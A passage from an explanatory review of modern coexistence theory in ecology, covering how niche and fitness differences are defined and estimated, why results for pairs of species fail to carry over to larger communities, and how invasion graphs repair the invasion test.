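A conservation manager who reads that a rare plant has "too small a niche difference" can't increase that difference directly. The manager can change the grazing or the water supply, and then has to recompute both the niche difference and the fitness difference.

Ecologists on both sides now seem to accept most of this. Peter Adler, whose 2007 paper helped to popularize the continuum, and Chuliang Song, whose 2019 paper attacked it, both contributed to *What Have We Learned From Empirical Applications of Modern Coexistence Theory?* (Adler, Detto and colleagues, 2026). They and their colleagues reviewed 84 empirical studies, 61 of which dealt with niche and fitness differences. They grant that estimating the two cannot give a biological explanation of why species coexist,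 and that there is no single correct way to split up an invasion growth rate. They defend the estimates as a way to compare systems with no biology in common, such as algae in a flask and grasses on a prairie. They would judge any particular split by whether it helps with the hypothesis that motivated the study.

Some uses pass that test easily. An ecologist can estimate ρ and κ₁/κ₂ for the same plants under normal and reduced rainfall, as one of the reviewed studies did. The estimates show whether drought pushes a pair towards exclusion, and whether it does so through a change in ρ, in κ₁/κ₂ or in both. This doesn't require the two to be independent. The ecologist would be mistaken only if they went on to assume that some other treatment could produce the same change in ρ without changing κ₁/κ₂.

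Song and colleagues' own standard is harder to meet. They hold that separating the contributions of the two terms requires knowing the underlying mechanistic model, which nobody knows for most communities. Sakarchi and Germain (2024) report that many ecologists consider models like MacArthur's antiquated because it is impractical to measure every parameter for every relevant resource. Theorists have more freedom because they can specify the model themselves. In *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences*, Pastore, Barabás and colleagues let two species evolve along a single trait axis in a consumer-resource model and track how both quantities change with the traits.

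## Does the verdict depend on how the two differences are defined and estimated?

Ecologists measure niche and fitness differences in different ways, so they can agree that two species coexist but disagree about why. Spaak, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of non-linear competitive interactions on quantifying niche and fitness differences*, count thirteen methods and see little consensus about which to use. All methods that reproduce the signs of the two invasion growth rates give the same verdict on coexistence, but they can differ on how large the niche difference is and what would change it. The verdict is more sensitive to how ecologists estimate competition from data than to which of these methods they use.

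### Two meanings of "stabilizing"

Chesson gave two of the definitions, one for two species and one for many, and neither is a special case of the other. Song and colleagues proved this, and they note that ecologists had rarely mentioned that "stabilizing" and "equalizing" each have two meanings.

The mismatch can make a claim true in one version and false in the other. In the earlier example of two consumers, one eats the two resources at rates 2 and 1 and the other at rates 1 and 2, with full stocks of 10 and mortalities of 10. If a harsher climate raises both mortalities to 15, the overlap stays at 0.80 and the fitness ratio stays at 1, so neither difference changes under the two-species definitions. But both intrinsic growth rates fall from 20 to 15, and by Chesson's conversion formula the stabilization A falls from 1.79 to 1.34. An ecologist using A would say that the climate had weakened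 stabilization by a quarter. The drop reflects a real change, since each species now recovers from rarity at a rate of 3 instead of 4.

### A definition built from growth rates

Most of the rival definitions try to extend the two-species version beyond the Lotka–Volterra model. Spaak and De Laender (2020) reviewed ten of them in *Intuitive and broadly applicable definitions of niche and fitness differences*. Most worked only for a specific model, and several broke down when species helped each other or in communities with more than two species. Some did not predict coexistence at all.

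Spaak and De Laender started instead from the values a niche difference should take in simple cases. It should be 0 when a competitor affects a species exactly as its own members do, and 1 when the competitor has no effect. It should be between 0 and 1 when competition is weaker between species than within them, negative when it is stronger, and above 1 when the other species helps.

Their definition meets these requirements by comparing three growth rates. Two are familiar, the intrinsic growth rate rᵢ and the invasion growth rate Rᵢ. The third, which they call the no-niche growth rate, is hypothetical. It is the rate at which species i would grow if an equivalent number of its own kind took the place of its established competitor. Writing it as Zᵢ, the niche difference Dᵢ and fitness difference Fᵢ are

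Dᵢ = (Rᵢ − Zᵢ) / (rᵢ − Zᵢ)

Fᵢ = Zᵢ / rᵢ

Dᵢ is 0 when Rᵢ equals Zᵢ, meaning the competitor affects species i just as more members of species i would, and 1 when Rᵢ equals rᵢ, meaning the competitor has no effect on species i.

It is difficult to decide what counts as an equivalent number, since one tree may use as much water as many herbs. Spaak and De Laender convert between species with a factor c, chosen so that both species have the same degree of overlap. In the first running example (a₁₂ = 0.8, a₂₁ = 0.5, everything else 1), c is 1.26, so one unit of species 2 counts as 1.26 units of species 1. Species 2 alone settles at an abundance of 1. Replacing it with 1.26 units of species 1 gives species 1 a no-niche growth rate of 1 − 1.26 = −0.26. For species 2, the conversion factor is 1/1.26 ≈ 0.79, so the rate is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21.

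| | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic growth rate | 1 | 1 |
| Invasion growth rate | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| No-niche growth rate | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Niche difference | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Fitness difference | −0.26 | 0.21 |

Both niche differences equal 1 − ρ, and F₁ is 1 − κ₂/κ₁, so for Lotka–Volterra competitors the definition gives back Chesson's two-species quantities. The definitions also combine into

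Rᵢ/rᵢ = 1 − (1 − Dᵢ)(1 − Fᵢ)

Species i can therefore invade whenever the product on the right is below 1. For species 1 the product is 0.63 × 1.26 = 0.80, so its invasion growth rate is 0.20.

The formulas need only growth rates, so an ecologist can apply them without fitting a model. Spaak and De Laender did this with two picocyanobacteria, tiny photosynthetic bacteria whose pigments absorb different colours of light. They grew each species alone from a low density, alone from above its equilibrium density, and in an established culture of the other species, to which they added it at 5% of its own equilibrium density. Each species could invade the other, and both niche differences lay between 0 and 1. The no-niche growth rate was slightly negative for one species and positive for the other, so the first would have disappeared without the difference in pigments. The conversion factors matched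 the species' relative total absorption of light, which supports interpreting c as a measure of how heavily a species uses shared resources. However, the no-niche rates were very small and barely visible in the growth curves.

The definition shares the limits of the invasion test. It assumes that positive invasion growth rates mean coexistence, which becomes doubtful with three or more species. It also assumes that a species never grows faster by becoming more common. If it does, as with animals that struggle to find mates at low density, the species can have several niche differences at once, and Spaak and De Laender say it is not yet clear how to interpret them.

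### Where the methods disagree

Many ecologists handle more complicated models with a shortcut, applying Chesson's formulas to the Lotka–Volterra model that has the same equilibria. Spaak and colleagues compared this shortcut with the growth-rate definition in four standard models, three with explicit resources and one of annual plants. The shortcut reproduces each species' equilibrium when alone and the equilibrium the two reach together, but not the invasion growth rates, for which the theory then uses it.

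The two consumers show how this goes wrong. When both resources have a full stock of 10, neither runs out, and both methods give a niche difference of 0.20. When the full stocks are 20 and 1, either species alone eats the second resource to extinction, so the two compete only for the first. Species 1 wins because it can break even on 5 units of that resource, while species 2 needs 10.

| Full stocks | Niche difference, straight-line shortcut | Niche difference, growth-rate definition | Outcome |
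|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Both persist |
| 20 and 1 | 0.20 | 0 | Species 1 excludes species 2 |

The shortcut still predicts the right winner, because the fitness ratio of 2.58 is far above the limit of 1.25. But although the two species have the same niche, an ecologist relying on the shortcut would report that their niches differed somewhat and that species 1 was too strong for the difference to matter.

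The two methods also classify mechanisms differently. Under the shortcut, changing mortality or resource supply is purely equalizing in the resource models, as in the consumer-resource formulas where neither quantity enters ρ. Under the growth-rate definition, nearly every change is both stabilizing and equalizing. Spaak and colleagues support the second view with an argument that doesn't depend on their own formula. In some conditions, changing the supply turns a priority effect into coexistence. Priority effects require each species to harm the other more than itself, and coexistence requires the reverse, so the change in supply must have altered the niche difference and can't be purely equalizing.

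A frost or a drought can be a purely equalizing change as long as competition stays close to linear and no resource runs out. Outside that range, the niche difference also depends on resource supply. It can rise and then fall as the first resource becomes more plentiful relative to the second, because both species may be limited by the same resource at either extreme.

No such test exists for annual plants. The two methods give a niche difference of zero in the same cases but classify changes differently, and Spaak and colleagues say they don't know which classification is more useful.

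*Different measures of niche and fitness differences tell different tales* (2023), by Spaak, Ke, Letten and De Laender, extends the comparison to four methods, each applied to the same simulated community and the same plant data. The methods disagreed about how resource supply affects niche and fitness differences in the simulation, and about the effects of plant traits in the plant data. This disagreement is more serious than a difference in scale, which a conversion formula could fix. An ecologist asking whether leaf size, for example, promotes coexistence through niches or through competitive strength could get different answers from different methods.

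### The rainfall experiment

Ecologists also have to estimate the growth rates and competition coefficients from data. A 2022 experiment by Van Dyke, Levine and Kraft shows how much the predicted outcome can depend on these estimates. They grew six species of annual plants under normal and reduced rain for one season, estimated ρ and κ₁/κ₂ for all 15 pairs, and predicted that drier conditions would change the outcome for 10 of them, from coexistence to exclusion or the reverse. The changes seemed more likely in pairs whose traits differed more.

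Armitage (2024), in *To remain modern the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigour*, re-analysed the data of Van Dyke and colleagues, who had assumed a Beverton–Holt model. In that model, a plant's seed output is its maximum output divided by a term that increases linearly with the number of neighbours. Armitage fitted this and six alternatives of similar complexity, then scored each on how well it should predict data left out of the fit. Three alternatives did better. The Beverton–Holt model was on average 12 points behind the best model for each species and treatment, while these three were within 3 points of it. Armitage used one of the three, a Beverton–Holt curve with an extra parameter that lets its shape vary.

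Under that model, only four of the 15 pairs were more likely than not to switch outcomes, and only two of those four were among the ten that the original analysis had scored as switching. The link between trait differences and changes in the fitness ratio was also no longer statistically significant.

Some of the drop comes from a stricter rule for counting a switch. Armitage calculates the probability of coexistence in one treatment and exclusion in the other. If a pair has a 70% chance of coexisting in normal rain and a 70% chance of exclusion in reduced rain, the most likely outcome changes from coexistence to exclusion. But the probability of a switch is only 49% if the two estimates are independent. Van Dyke and colleagues used the median estimates, which would count the same pair as a switch.

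In another test, Armitage kept the original Beverton–Holt equations, carried the uncertainty in each parameter through to the final prediction, and checked whether the data favoured a clear outcome over a pair sitting on the boundary between coexistence and exclusion. The data favoured a clear outcome for only 9 of the 30 predictions (15 pairs in two treatments). This result is more damaging than the one from replacing the model, because it holds even if the original model was right.

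The better-fitting model predicts equilibrium densities up to six times higher than the Beverton–Holt model does, and the experiment included no plots near either model's equilibrium. The invasion test uses those densities, so it relies on extrapolation, and no one knows which model's extrapolation is more realistic. The re-analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt the ten switches but does not establish which pairs really switch.

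Model selection can also rule out a coexistence mechanism before it is measured. Adler and colleagues describe this mistake in the grassland work of Chu and Adler, who left out year-to-year variation in competition because a statistical criterion favoured the simpler model. They later realized that the storage effect couldn't operate without that variation, so their choice had set it to zero. Adler and colleagues now recommend keeping such terms when the hypothesis is about them and reporting the extra uncertainty.

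### How far the estimates can be trusted

Testing a fitted model on data not used to fit it is the surest way to settle such disputes, but ecologists rarely do so. Of the 84 empirical studies in Adler and colleagues' review, 64 fitted a model. Only 6 of these checked it against independent data, another 9 checked it only against the data used to fit it, and 49 did neither. Of the 43 studies that measured niche and fitness differences, 4 used independent data. Adler and colleagues include many of their own papers in this criticism.

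Some known errors also bias estimates of ρ downward. When ecologists miscount neighbours, the fitted model tends to overstate competition within a species and understate competition between species. Seeds arriving from outside a small plot can also make competition within a species look stronger than it is. If two species have identical niches, so that ρ is 1, and the estimates of self-limitation are 10% too high while those of cross-competition are 10% too low, the estimated ρ is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82. A pair that can't stably coexist then appears able to do so at fitness ratios up to 1.22. Experiments that control plant density largely avoid the miscounting problem. Leaving out an environmental factor that affects both species can distort estimates even more, so that competitors seem to help each other.

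Some results in the review still hold across many species pairs. Studies of evolutionary relatedness have often found that distant relatives differ more in competitive strength than in niche, which weakens the old assumption that distant relatives coexist more easily. Microbes that build up in the soil around a plant can increase niche differences, as ecologists had expected, but they often favour one competitor by enough to cancel the benefit. The results of the nine studies of water supply, by contrast, varied widely, both between studies and among pairs within a study. Adler and colleagues conclude that ecologists learn little from measuring niche and fitness differences once, in one community, and that the value lies in comparisons.

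### Measures without mechanisms

A comparison still depends on how the differences are defined, because every way of dividing up an invasion growth rate compares the real community with an imaginary one. To measure how much a trade-off in resource use helps coexistence, one could imagine species that respond identically to every resource, or a world in which only one resource is limiting. The no-niche growth rate is another such baseline. Adler and colleagues would choose the baseline to suit the hypothesis being tested. Testing some hypotheses requires neither the niche difference nor the fitness difference. For example, to find out whether a warmer climate threatens coexistence, it's enough to check whether both species can still invade.

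This is a reasonable rule for choosing among definitions, but it doesn't answer the objection of Mark McPeek and Peter Abrams, who each published a book on the subject in 2022. According to Adler and colleagues, McPeek and Abrams hold that progress requires explaining coexistence through the underlying biological processes and traits. The same niche difference, say 0.37, could come from diets, predators, soil microbes or the timing of growth. Adler and colleagues reply that the measures can be a first step towards finding the process, and that newer methods can attribute parts of an invasion growth rate to particular traits.

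Some of their own work supports McPeek and Abrams. Several of them had proposed that plants competing for water coexist through a trade-off between fast growth and tolerance of dry soil. They couldn't test this proposal by measuring niche and fitness differences in the field, because neither number contains information about the trade-off. Testing it requires a model that includes the plants' physiology.

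Niche overlap alone also doesn't determine whether two species fluctuate together. In *Niche Overlap Is Not Enough*, Goldberg, Shtossel and colleagues (2026) used a consumer-resource model with separate parameters for how much a species gains from a resource and how much of it the species removes. Many combinations of gains and removals produce the same overlap. They randomly generated many combinations with the same overlap and let the resources fluctuate. In some of these communities the two species rose and fell together, and in others one rose as the other fell.

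The direction depended on whether the species differed more in what they gained or in what they removed. If each species benefits from a different resource but both deplete the two resources in the same way, a good year for one resource helps one species, which then depletes the other's resource. If both species benefit from both resources but deplete different ones, a good year helps both. Goldberg and colleagues found a matching pattern in published data on 20 strains of bacteria grown together in 32 mixtures of carbon sources. The mismatch between gains and removals predicted how the strains' abundances varied together (p = 0.005), while a proxy for overall niche difference did not (p = 0.46).

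All the simulated pairs coexisted, so the result doesn't contradict Chesson's inequality. It concerns what happens to species that already live together. Someone managing two such species could use ρ and κ₁/κ₂ to predict that both should persist, but would need to know what each gains and removes to predict whether a bad year for one will be bad for the other.

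## Why do results for pairs of species fail to carry over to many species?

Chesson's inequality determines whether two Lotka–Volterra competitors coexist. Studying a meadow or a microbial community one pair at a time works only if each pair behaves the same way when the rest of the community is present. Often it doesn't, because a third species changes the abundance of the second and therefore the pressure that the second puts on the first. Ecologists call this an indirect effect. If species 3 suppresses species 2, which suppresses species 1, then species 3 can help species 1 while competing with it.

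An indirect effect works only by changing species' abundances, not their competition coefficients. *Higher‐Order Interactions Can Promote Coexistence by Rewiring Intransitivities Into Competitive Networks* (2026) defines higher‐order interactions as cases in which a third species modifies the interaction between two others. Ecologists have often used them to explain diverse communities, but all four failures below occur without them, in ordinary Lotka–Volterra models with fixed coefficients.

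### A loser that survives

Barabás and colleagues give an example of three species that can live together even though they fail the invasion test. Its coefficients are absolute losses of growth, as in the consumer-resource model, so a species grows at its intrinsic rate minus the sum of its losses.

| | Intrinsic growth rate | Loss per unit of species 1 | Loss per unit of species 2 | Loss per unit of species 3 | Abundance when all three are present |
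|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Species 2 | 0.61 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Species 3 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.28 |

Alone, species 2 settles at an abundance of 0.61. At that abundance, it lowers species 1's growth rate by 1.1 × 0.61 = 0.671, from 0.55 to −0.121. Species 1 therefore declines, and species 2 excludes it.

With species 3 present, species 2 reaches an abundance of only about 0.15, which lowers species 1's growth rate by about 0.16. Species 3 lowers it by another 0.34. After this total reduction of 0.50, species 1 has a growth rate of 0.05, which self-limitation reduces to zero once its abundance reaches 0.05. Per unit of abundance, species 3 harms species 1 more than species 2 does (1.2 against 1.1), but species 1 persists because species 3 keeps species 2 scarce.

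The three-species equilibrium is stable, so the community recovers from small disturbances. The table shows how each species fares in the invasion test.

| Species removed | What the others settle to | Growth rate of the removed species on its return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Species 2 alone, or species 3 alone, depending on which was ahead | −0.121 or +0.046 |
| 2 | Species 1 and 3 together | +0.052 |
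| 3 | Species 2 alone | −0.007 |

Species 3 fails the test outright, and species 1 fails it whenever species 2 was ahead of species 3. Barabás and colleagues conclude that invasion analysis wrongly rules out coexistence here. They add that, for quite a wide range of starting abundances, species 1 can grow from an arbitrarily low abundance and join the other two.

That range has a limit. Once species 2 has settled alone at 0.61, neither of the others can return, so the community has two stable end points, one with all three species and one with only species 2. The test is wrong about whether the three species can go on living together as they are. It does give reason to doubt that each could return after nearly dying out, although a single failed invasion doesn't show how likely the community is to lose species.

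### Rock, paper, scissors

The test can also be wrong in the other direction. In rock-paper-scissors competition, which ecologists call intransitive, each species excludes one of the others and loses to the third, so there is no best competitor. Robert May and Warren Leonard analysed the standard model in 1975.

Suppose all three species have an intrinsic growth rate of 1 and limit themselves with strength 1. Each species' growth rate falls by 0.5 per unit of the species it beats and by a larger amount, L, per unit of the species that beats it. Without rock, scissors excludes paper and settles at an abundance of 1. Rock then returns at a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. By symmetry, paper and scissors also return at 0.5 when each is the missing species, so all three pass the invasion test whatever L is.

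What happens to them still depends on L. While scissors dominates, rock grows at a rate of 0.5 and paper declines, with a growth rate of L − 1. Paper has to recover once rock takes over, and how far it has fallen by then determines whether the cycle dies down or grows.

| L | Invasion growth rate of every species | Rate at which the losing species shrinks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Oscillations die down and all three persist |
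| 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Oscillations grow and the community collapses |

With L at 1.7, each species loses more while it is declining than it regains while it is growing. Each takeover lasts about 1.4 times as long as the one before (0.7/0.5), and the rare species gets rarer each time. No abundance reaches zero in the equations, but a real population consists of whole individuals, so one species eventually dies out. One of the remaining two then excludes the other.

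Mutual invasibility fails here because each species invades a community of one species that is already being replaced. The growth rate of 0.5 is correct, but only while the current dominant species remains dominant.

### Three species in a row

Two competitors coexist if each limits its own growth more than the other's. Barabás and colleagues show that this rule, which ecologists often apply to whole communities, fails to carry over to them even when no species form a rock-paper-scissors loop.

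In one example, three species are spaced a distance δ apart along a trait axis, such as beak depth. Competition falls off with distance d as exp(−d⁴), a curve with a flatter top and steeper sides than a bell curve. At δ = 0.5, each outer species competes with the middle one with strength α = 0.94, and the outer two compete with each other with strength β = 0.37. Each species limits itself with strength 1.

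If every species has an intrinsic growth rate of 1, any two of them coexist, but all three do not. The outer two settle at 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73 each. Together they reduce the middle species' growth rate by 2 × 0.94 × 0.73 = 1.37, which is more than its intrinsic rate, so the middle species dies out.

Perhaps a faster growth rate, m, would save it. To invade the outer pair, the middle species needs

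m > 2α/(1 + β)

On the other hand, if m is too high, the middle species settles at an abundance of m by itself and keeps the outer ones out. To avoid this,

m < 1/α

Both can hold only if 1 + β > 2α². The table gives the limits for several distances.

| Distance δ | α | β | m must exceed | m must stay below | Coexistence possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 1.06 | No |
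| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 1.54 | 1.27 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.001 | 1.33 | 1.51 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.000 | 0.74 | 2.72 | Yes |

Barabás and colleagues reach the same condition from Chesson's many-species quantities. They choose growth rates that make every fitness difference zero, so that only the stabilization A matters, and find that A has the same sign as 1 + β − 2α². At δ = 0.5 their choice puts m at 1.11, which lies in the gap between the two limits. No species can invade, and whichever arrives first wins, either the middle species or the outer pair. (Their formula gives a negative abundance to a resident that would really have been excluded, so the size of A means little in this case, but its sign is right.)

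A is zero when the species are identical and becomes negative as they begin to differ. Moving the species apart reduces competition between every pair, but makes the community less able to coexist until δ reaches about 0.77.

The result depends on the shape of the competition curve. With an ordinary bell curve, β equals α⁴ and the condition becomes (1 − α²)² > 0, which always holds. Coexistence is then always possible, but the range of m that allows it can be less than 1% wide. For neighbours with α = 0.94, m would have to lie between 1.056 and 1.064.

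### Missing residents

To run the invasion test on a community of 100 species, an ecologist has to work out the long-run state of 100 communities of 99 species, each missing one of the original species. Barabás and colleagues point out that a 99-species community is about as hard to analyse as the full one, so the test multiplies the work by roughly a hundred.

Worse, the 99 residents may not be able to live together. Barabás and colleagues cite Ted Case's 1990 work showing that removing one species from a species-rich community often causes others to die out. The invasion growth rate is then undefined in the usual sense, because the resident community it refers to doesn't exist. In the first example, only one of the three resident pairs could coexist.

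The problem is common in data. Spaak, Carpentier and De Laender (2021), in *Species richness increases fitness differences, but does not affect niche differences*, collected 33 published interaction matrices for communities of three to nine species, mostly plants, and split them into every possible smaller community. Of the 2,296 with complete data, they could calculate niche and fitness differences for only 920. In the other 1,376 (60%), at least one set of residents could not stably coexist without the invader.

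The test does work in large communities if the interactions are simple enough. Under diffuse competition, every species limits itself with one common strength and limits all others with another, so the state of the residents is easy to calculate. Chesson's many-species formulas often assume this. Spaak and Schreiber (2023), in *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up*, trace the general version of the test to a 1967 paper by MacArthur and Levins and call it merely a heuristic. They set out to replace it with a version that also covers the smaller communities left after extinctions.

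It is much less certain how often removing one species drives others extinct in nature. *Beyond pairwise mechanisms of species coexistence in complex communities* (2017) describes mechanisms in diverse networks that could cause such cascades, but says that ecologists know too little to judge how important these mechanisms are. *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms* (2025) reports that laboratory communities assembled from 16 bacterial species had no keystone species, meaning species whose loss has an outsized effect on the rest. Cascades may therefore be rarer in some real communities than in randomly generated models.

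### What happens in flasks

Experiments with microbes most directly test whether coexistence in pairs predicts coexistence in larger communities, because researchers can grow every pair and then all the species together under the same conditions. The results so far are mixed.

Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017), in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, grew mixtures drawn from eight species of soil bacteria. They ran five cycles of 48 hours, diluting each culture 1,500-fold into fresh medium between cycles, and recorded which species were left. They used the results for pairs to predict which species would survive in larger mixtures, assuming that species that all coexist with each other in pairs survive and that a species excluded by any survivor dies out.

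The rule predicted survival in three-species mixtures with about 90% accuracy. For mixtures of seven or eight species, Friedman and colleagues also needed the three-species results to reach similar accuracy. So even in the most favourable experiment, pair results alone became less informative as the number of species grew. A Lotka–Volterra model fitted to the single-species and pair cultures did no better than the rule, although it used the measured strength of each interaction and not just the outcome of each pairing.

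Two later experiments with small communities gave similar results. *Cooperative growth in microbial communities is a driver of multistability* (2024) describes a six-species community that could settle into any of four stable states, each dominated by a different species. All six pairings of the dominant species showed priority effects, and the pair results reproduced the four states. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* (2025) describes cultures of yeast, *E. coli* and a competing bacterium. Pair results did not match the outcomes of 8 of 36 three-species cultures (22%). In all eight, yeast persisted when the pair results implied that it should not.

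Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, worked in the opposite direction. They started with 12 communities that were already stable in the laboratory, each with three to ten species. They then grew the members of these communities in pairs, in hundreds of competition experiments under the same conditions as the full communities. In most pairs, one species excluded the other, even though the two had coexisted in the full community.

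Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their species. Friedman and colleagues mixed species and observed which survived. All three survived in only 13 of their 56 trios, so testing the rule mostly meant predicting which species would die out. Chang and colleagues studied only species that had already survived together, and one would expect some members of such a community to depend on others. A rule that is right about most random mixtures can therefore be wrong about the communities that persist.

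Rock-paper-scissors loops don't explain the survivors, because Chang and colleagues found that exclusion was strongly hierarchical. If A beat B and B beat C, A generally beat C too. Fungi that compete for space may be different. *Diversity begets diversity in competition for space* reports pairwise contests among 37 wood-decay fungi on agar. In models of species-rich communities based on those contests, intransitive loops allowed the weakest species to survive.

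### Why pairs become less informative

Chang and colleagues left open what keeps the weaker species alive. It could be higher-order interactions or facilitation, such as when one microbe feeds on another's waste. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026), in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, tested whether indirect effects alone could do it. They drew random interaction coefficients for pools of 80 species, ran the Lotka–Volterra equations until the communities settled, and checked whether the survivors included pairs that would exclude each other in isolation. When interactions were competitive and varied enough, most stable communities contained at least one such pair.

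In model communities of ten species, one species could exclude the other in as many as 60% of pairs, close to the 60–70% found in some experiments. But the models produced too many rock-paper-scissors trios, which were about 25% of the trios made up entirely of excluding pairs, compared with 0–0.3% in the laboratory. Adding a competitive hierarchy to the random coefficients greatly reduced this share without removing the excluding pairs. *Multispecies Coexistence Emerges From Pairwise Exclusions in Communities With Competitive Hierarchy* reaches the same conclusion with models in which species trade off one ability against another. Indirect effects can therefore explain what Chang and colleagues saw, though matching the pattern doesn't prove that these effects caused it.

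The first example, with three species, shows that indirect effects can outweigh direct ones. Species 3 directly harms species 1, yet raising species 3's intrinsic growth rate from 0.420 to 0.425 increases species 1's equilibrium abundance from 0.051 to 0.090, because species 2 becomes scarcer. Raising species 1's own growth rate from 0.55 to 0.56 lowers its abundance to 0.042, because species 1 then further suppresses species 3, which was protecting it from species 2.

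In larger communities, the total effect of one species on another is the sum of its direct effect, the effects that pass through one other species, those that pass through two, and so on. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi measure how much the long chains matter with a number called collectivity, which is roughly the factor by which effects grow or shrink with each extra link (mathematically, the spectral radius of the interaction matrix without self-limitation). When collectivity is below 1, long chains fade out and direct effects are a reasonable guide to total effects. When it is above 1, each longer set of chains matters more than the last, and direct effects are no longer correlated with total effects. In the three-species example, collectivity is 1.9. It tends to rise with both the number of species and the average strength of competition, which would explain why Friedman and colleagues could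 predict trios from pairs but needed more than pairs for sets of eight.

An ecologist who knew every coefficient exactly could still solve the equations for the whole community, but real estimates contain errors, and strong indirect effects magnify them. In the three-species example, lowering species 3's growth rate from 0.42 to 0.41 removes the equilibrium at which all three persist. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi measure this sensitivity with the condition number, which is 1 when a calculation doesn't magnify errors. They find that with errors of about 10% in the coefficients, about half of the sets of species predicted to coexist would actually do so when the condition number is 5, and only 15% when it is 20.

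Results for pairs can also fail to carry over to many species in models without fixed coefficients. *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource* (Manhart and Shakhnovich, 2018) models microbial strains that differ in how fast they grow and how long they take to start growing. Strains that coexisted in pairs did not all coexist together, and a strain that won every pairwise contest could die out in the mixture.

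### Niche and fitness differences as species accumulate

Spaak and colleagues asked what happens to niche and fitness differences themselves as the number of species increases. They used the growth-rate definition, in which the fitness difference F is negative for a species that would lose if niches were identical. For a Lotka–Volterra community they proved that

- a species' niche difference is a weighted average of its niche differences with each competitor;
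- 1 − F is a weighted sum of the values of 1 − F for each pair, where the weight is the competitor's abundance among the residents divided by its abundance alone.

Adding competitors usually makes F more negative because F is a sum over competitors, but it leaves the niche difference about the same because that is an average. For example, each new competitor of a bird eats some of the same foods as the bird and some different ones, so the share of overlap stays about the same. But the bird now faces the combined demand for food of all its competitors.

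Diffuse competition is the simplest example. Suppose every species has a growth rate of 1, limits itself with strength 1 and limits every other species with strength 0.5.

| Number of species | Niche difference | Fitness difference F | Invasion growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.10 |

F measures one species against all the others combined. Because the species are identical in strength, F does not measure a weakness of any one of them.

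Spaak and colleagues suggest that fitness differences will keep increasing until they exceed the constant niche differences, which would limit the number of species. But F levels off in their formula. In the table it approaches −1, and the invasion growth rate approaches zero without becoming negative, so equal competitors never reach the limit. Unequal competitors do, because a species needs a higher intrinsic growth rate to invade as the number of competitors rises. It needs a rate above 0.5 with one competitor and above 0.9 with nine, so with nine, a disadvantage of just over 10% is enough to exclude it.

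They checked the result in about 2.2 million simulated communities of two to six species, with and without facilitation, missing links and higher-order interactions. Fitness differences strengthened as the number of species increased in all of these settings. Niche differences stayed level when interactions were weak but rose towards 1 when interactions were strong, because strongly competing communities seldom had residents that could coexist, and those without such residents dropped out of the analysis. In the published matrices, the niche difference fell by an average of only 0.028 per added species, and fitness differences strengthened in all but one dataset.

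These matrices came from experiments on pairs, so they show what follows if pairwise coefficients stay the same in a larger community, but not whether they do. The result also depends on how species join the community. If they divide a fixed range of resources more finely as their number grows, neighbours overlap more and niche differences shrink. Spaak and colleagues also report that other definitions of niche and fitness differences give different results.

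The same analysis found species that persisted despite a negative niche difference, which would rule out coexistence in a competing pair. This happened in 95 communities, about 4% of those with complete data. In a larger community, a species that limits its competitors more than itself can survive if it is strong enough and the others have positive niche differences.

Results from pairs can still contribute to estimates for a larger community, although they can't establish coexistence on their own. Spaak and colleagues propose estimating a species' niche difference in a community by averaging its niche differences across pairs. Estimating its fitness difference takes one more experiment, in which the species are grown together to measure each one's abundance relative to its abundance when grown alone. The researchers have not yet validated this method against measured invasions, which would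 take a separate multi-species experiment for every species.

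## Can the invasion test be repaired for many species?

Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022), in *Permanence via invasion graphs*, repaired the invasion test for communities in which no series of invasions leads back to where it began. They proved that in these communities the signs of the invasion growth rates are enough to determine whether all the species persist. Spaak and Schreiber turned the theorem into a procedure for ecologists that works even when removing one species makes others die out, a case in which the ordinary test fails.

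The repaired test is about permanence. A community is permanent if there is some minimum abundance that every species eventually stays above, whatever the starting abundances, as long as none of them is zero. This standard is demanding because the community must recover even from a disaster that leaves only a few individuals of several species.

### The procedure and the theorem

1. List every set of species, apart from the full one, that has an equilibrium with all its members present. The empty set counts, and so do unstable equilibria. In a Lotka–Volterra model, this means solving one set of linear equations per combination of species.
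2. For each set, compute the invasion growth rate of every missing species.
3. Draw the invasion graph, with an arrow from one set to another if every species gained can invade the old set and no species lost can invade the new one.
4. Check whether any path of arrows returns to its start.
5. If none does, find the sets that lack a given species and that no other missing species can enter. The community is permanent if the given species can invade all such sets, and if this holds for every species.

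If the graph has no cycles and each listed set has at least one missing species that can invade it, the theorem behind these steps guarantees that the full community is permanent and stays permanent if the growth rates change slightly. Step 5 is a shorter way to check the same thing, because any set it skips is open to some other invader. If the growth functions are smooth, a single listed set that no missing species can invade rules out permanence, even if the graph has cycles.

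When some of its species are close to extinction, a community can pass from one listed set to another only along the arrows. If there are no cycles, it can never return to a set it has left. There are finitely many sets, and each has an invader that pushes the community onwards, so the community eventually moves away from extinction altogether.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- each starting point leads to only one future;
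- populations stay bounded;
- no missing species has an invasion growth rate of exactly zero;
- the list of resident species determines which missing species can invade.

Lotka–Volterra models with bounded populations always meet the last of these and almost always meet the third. Other models can fail the last one. For example, a predator and its prey may either stay at an unstable equilibrium or cycle, and a second predator may be able to invade during the cycles but not at the equilibrium. In that case, knowing which species are resident isn't enough to tell whether the second predator can invade.

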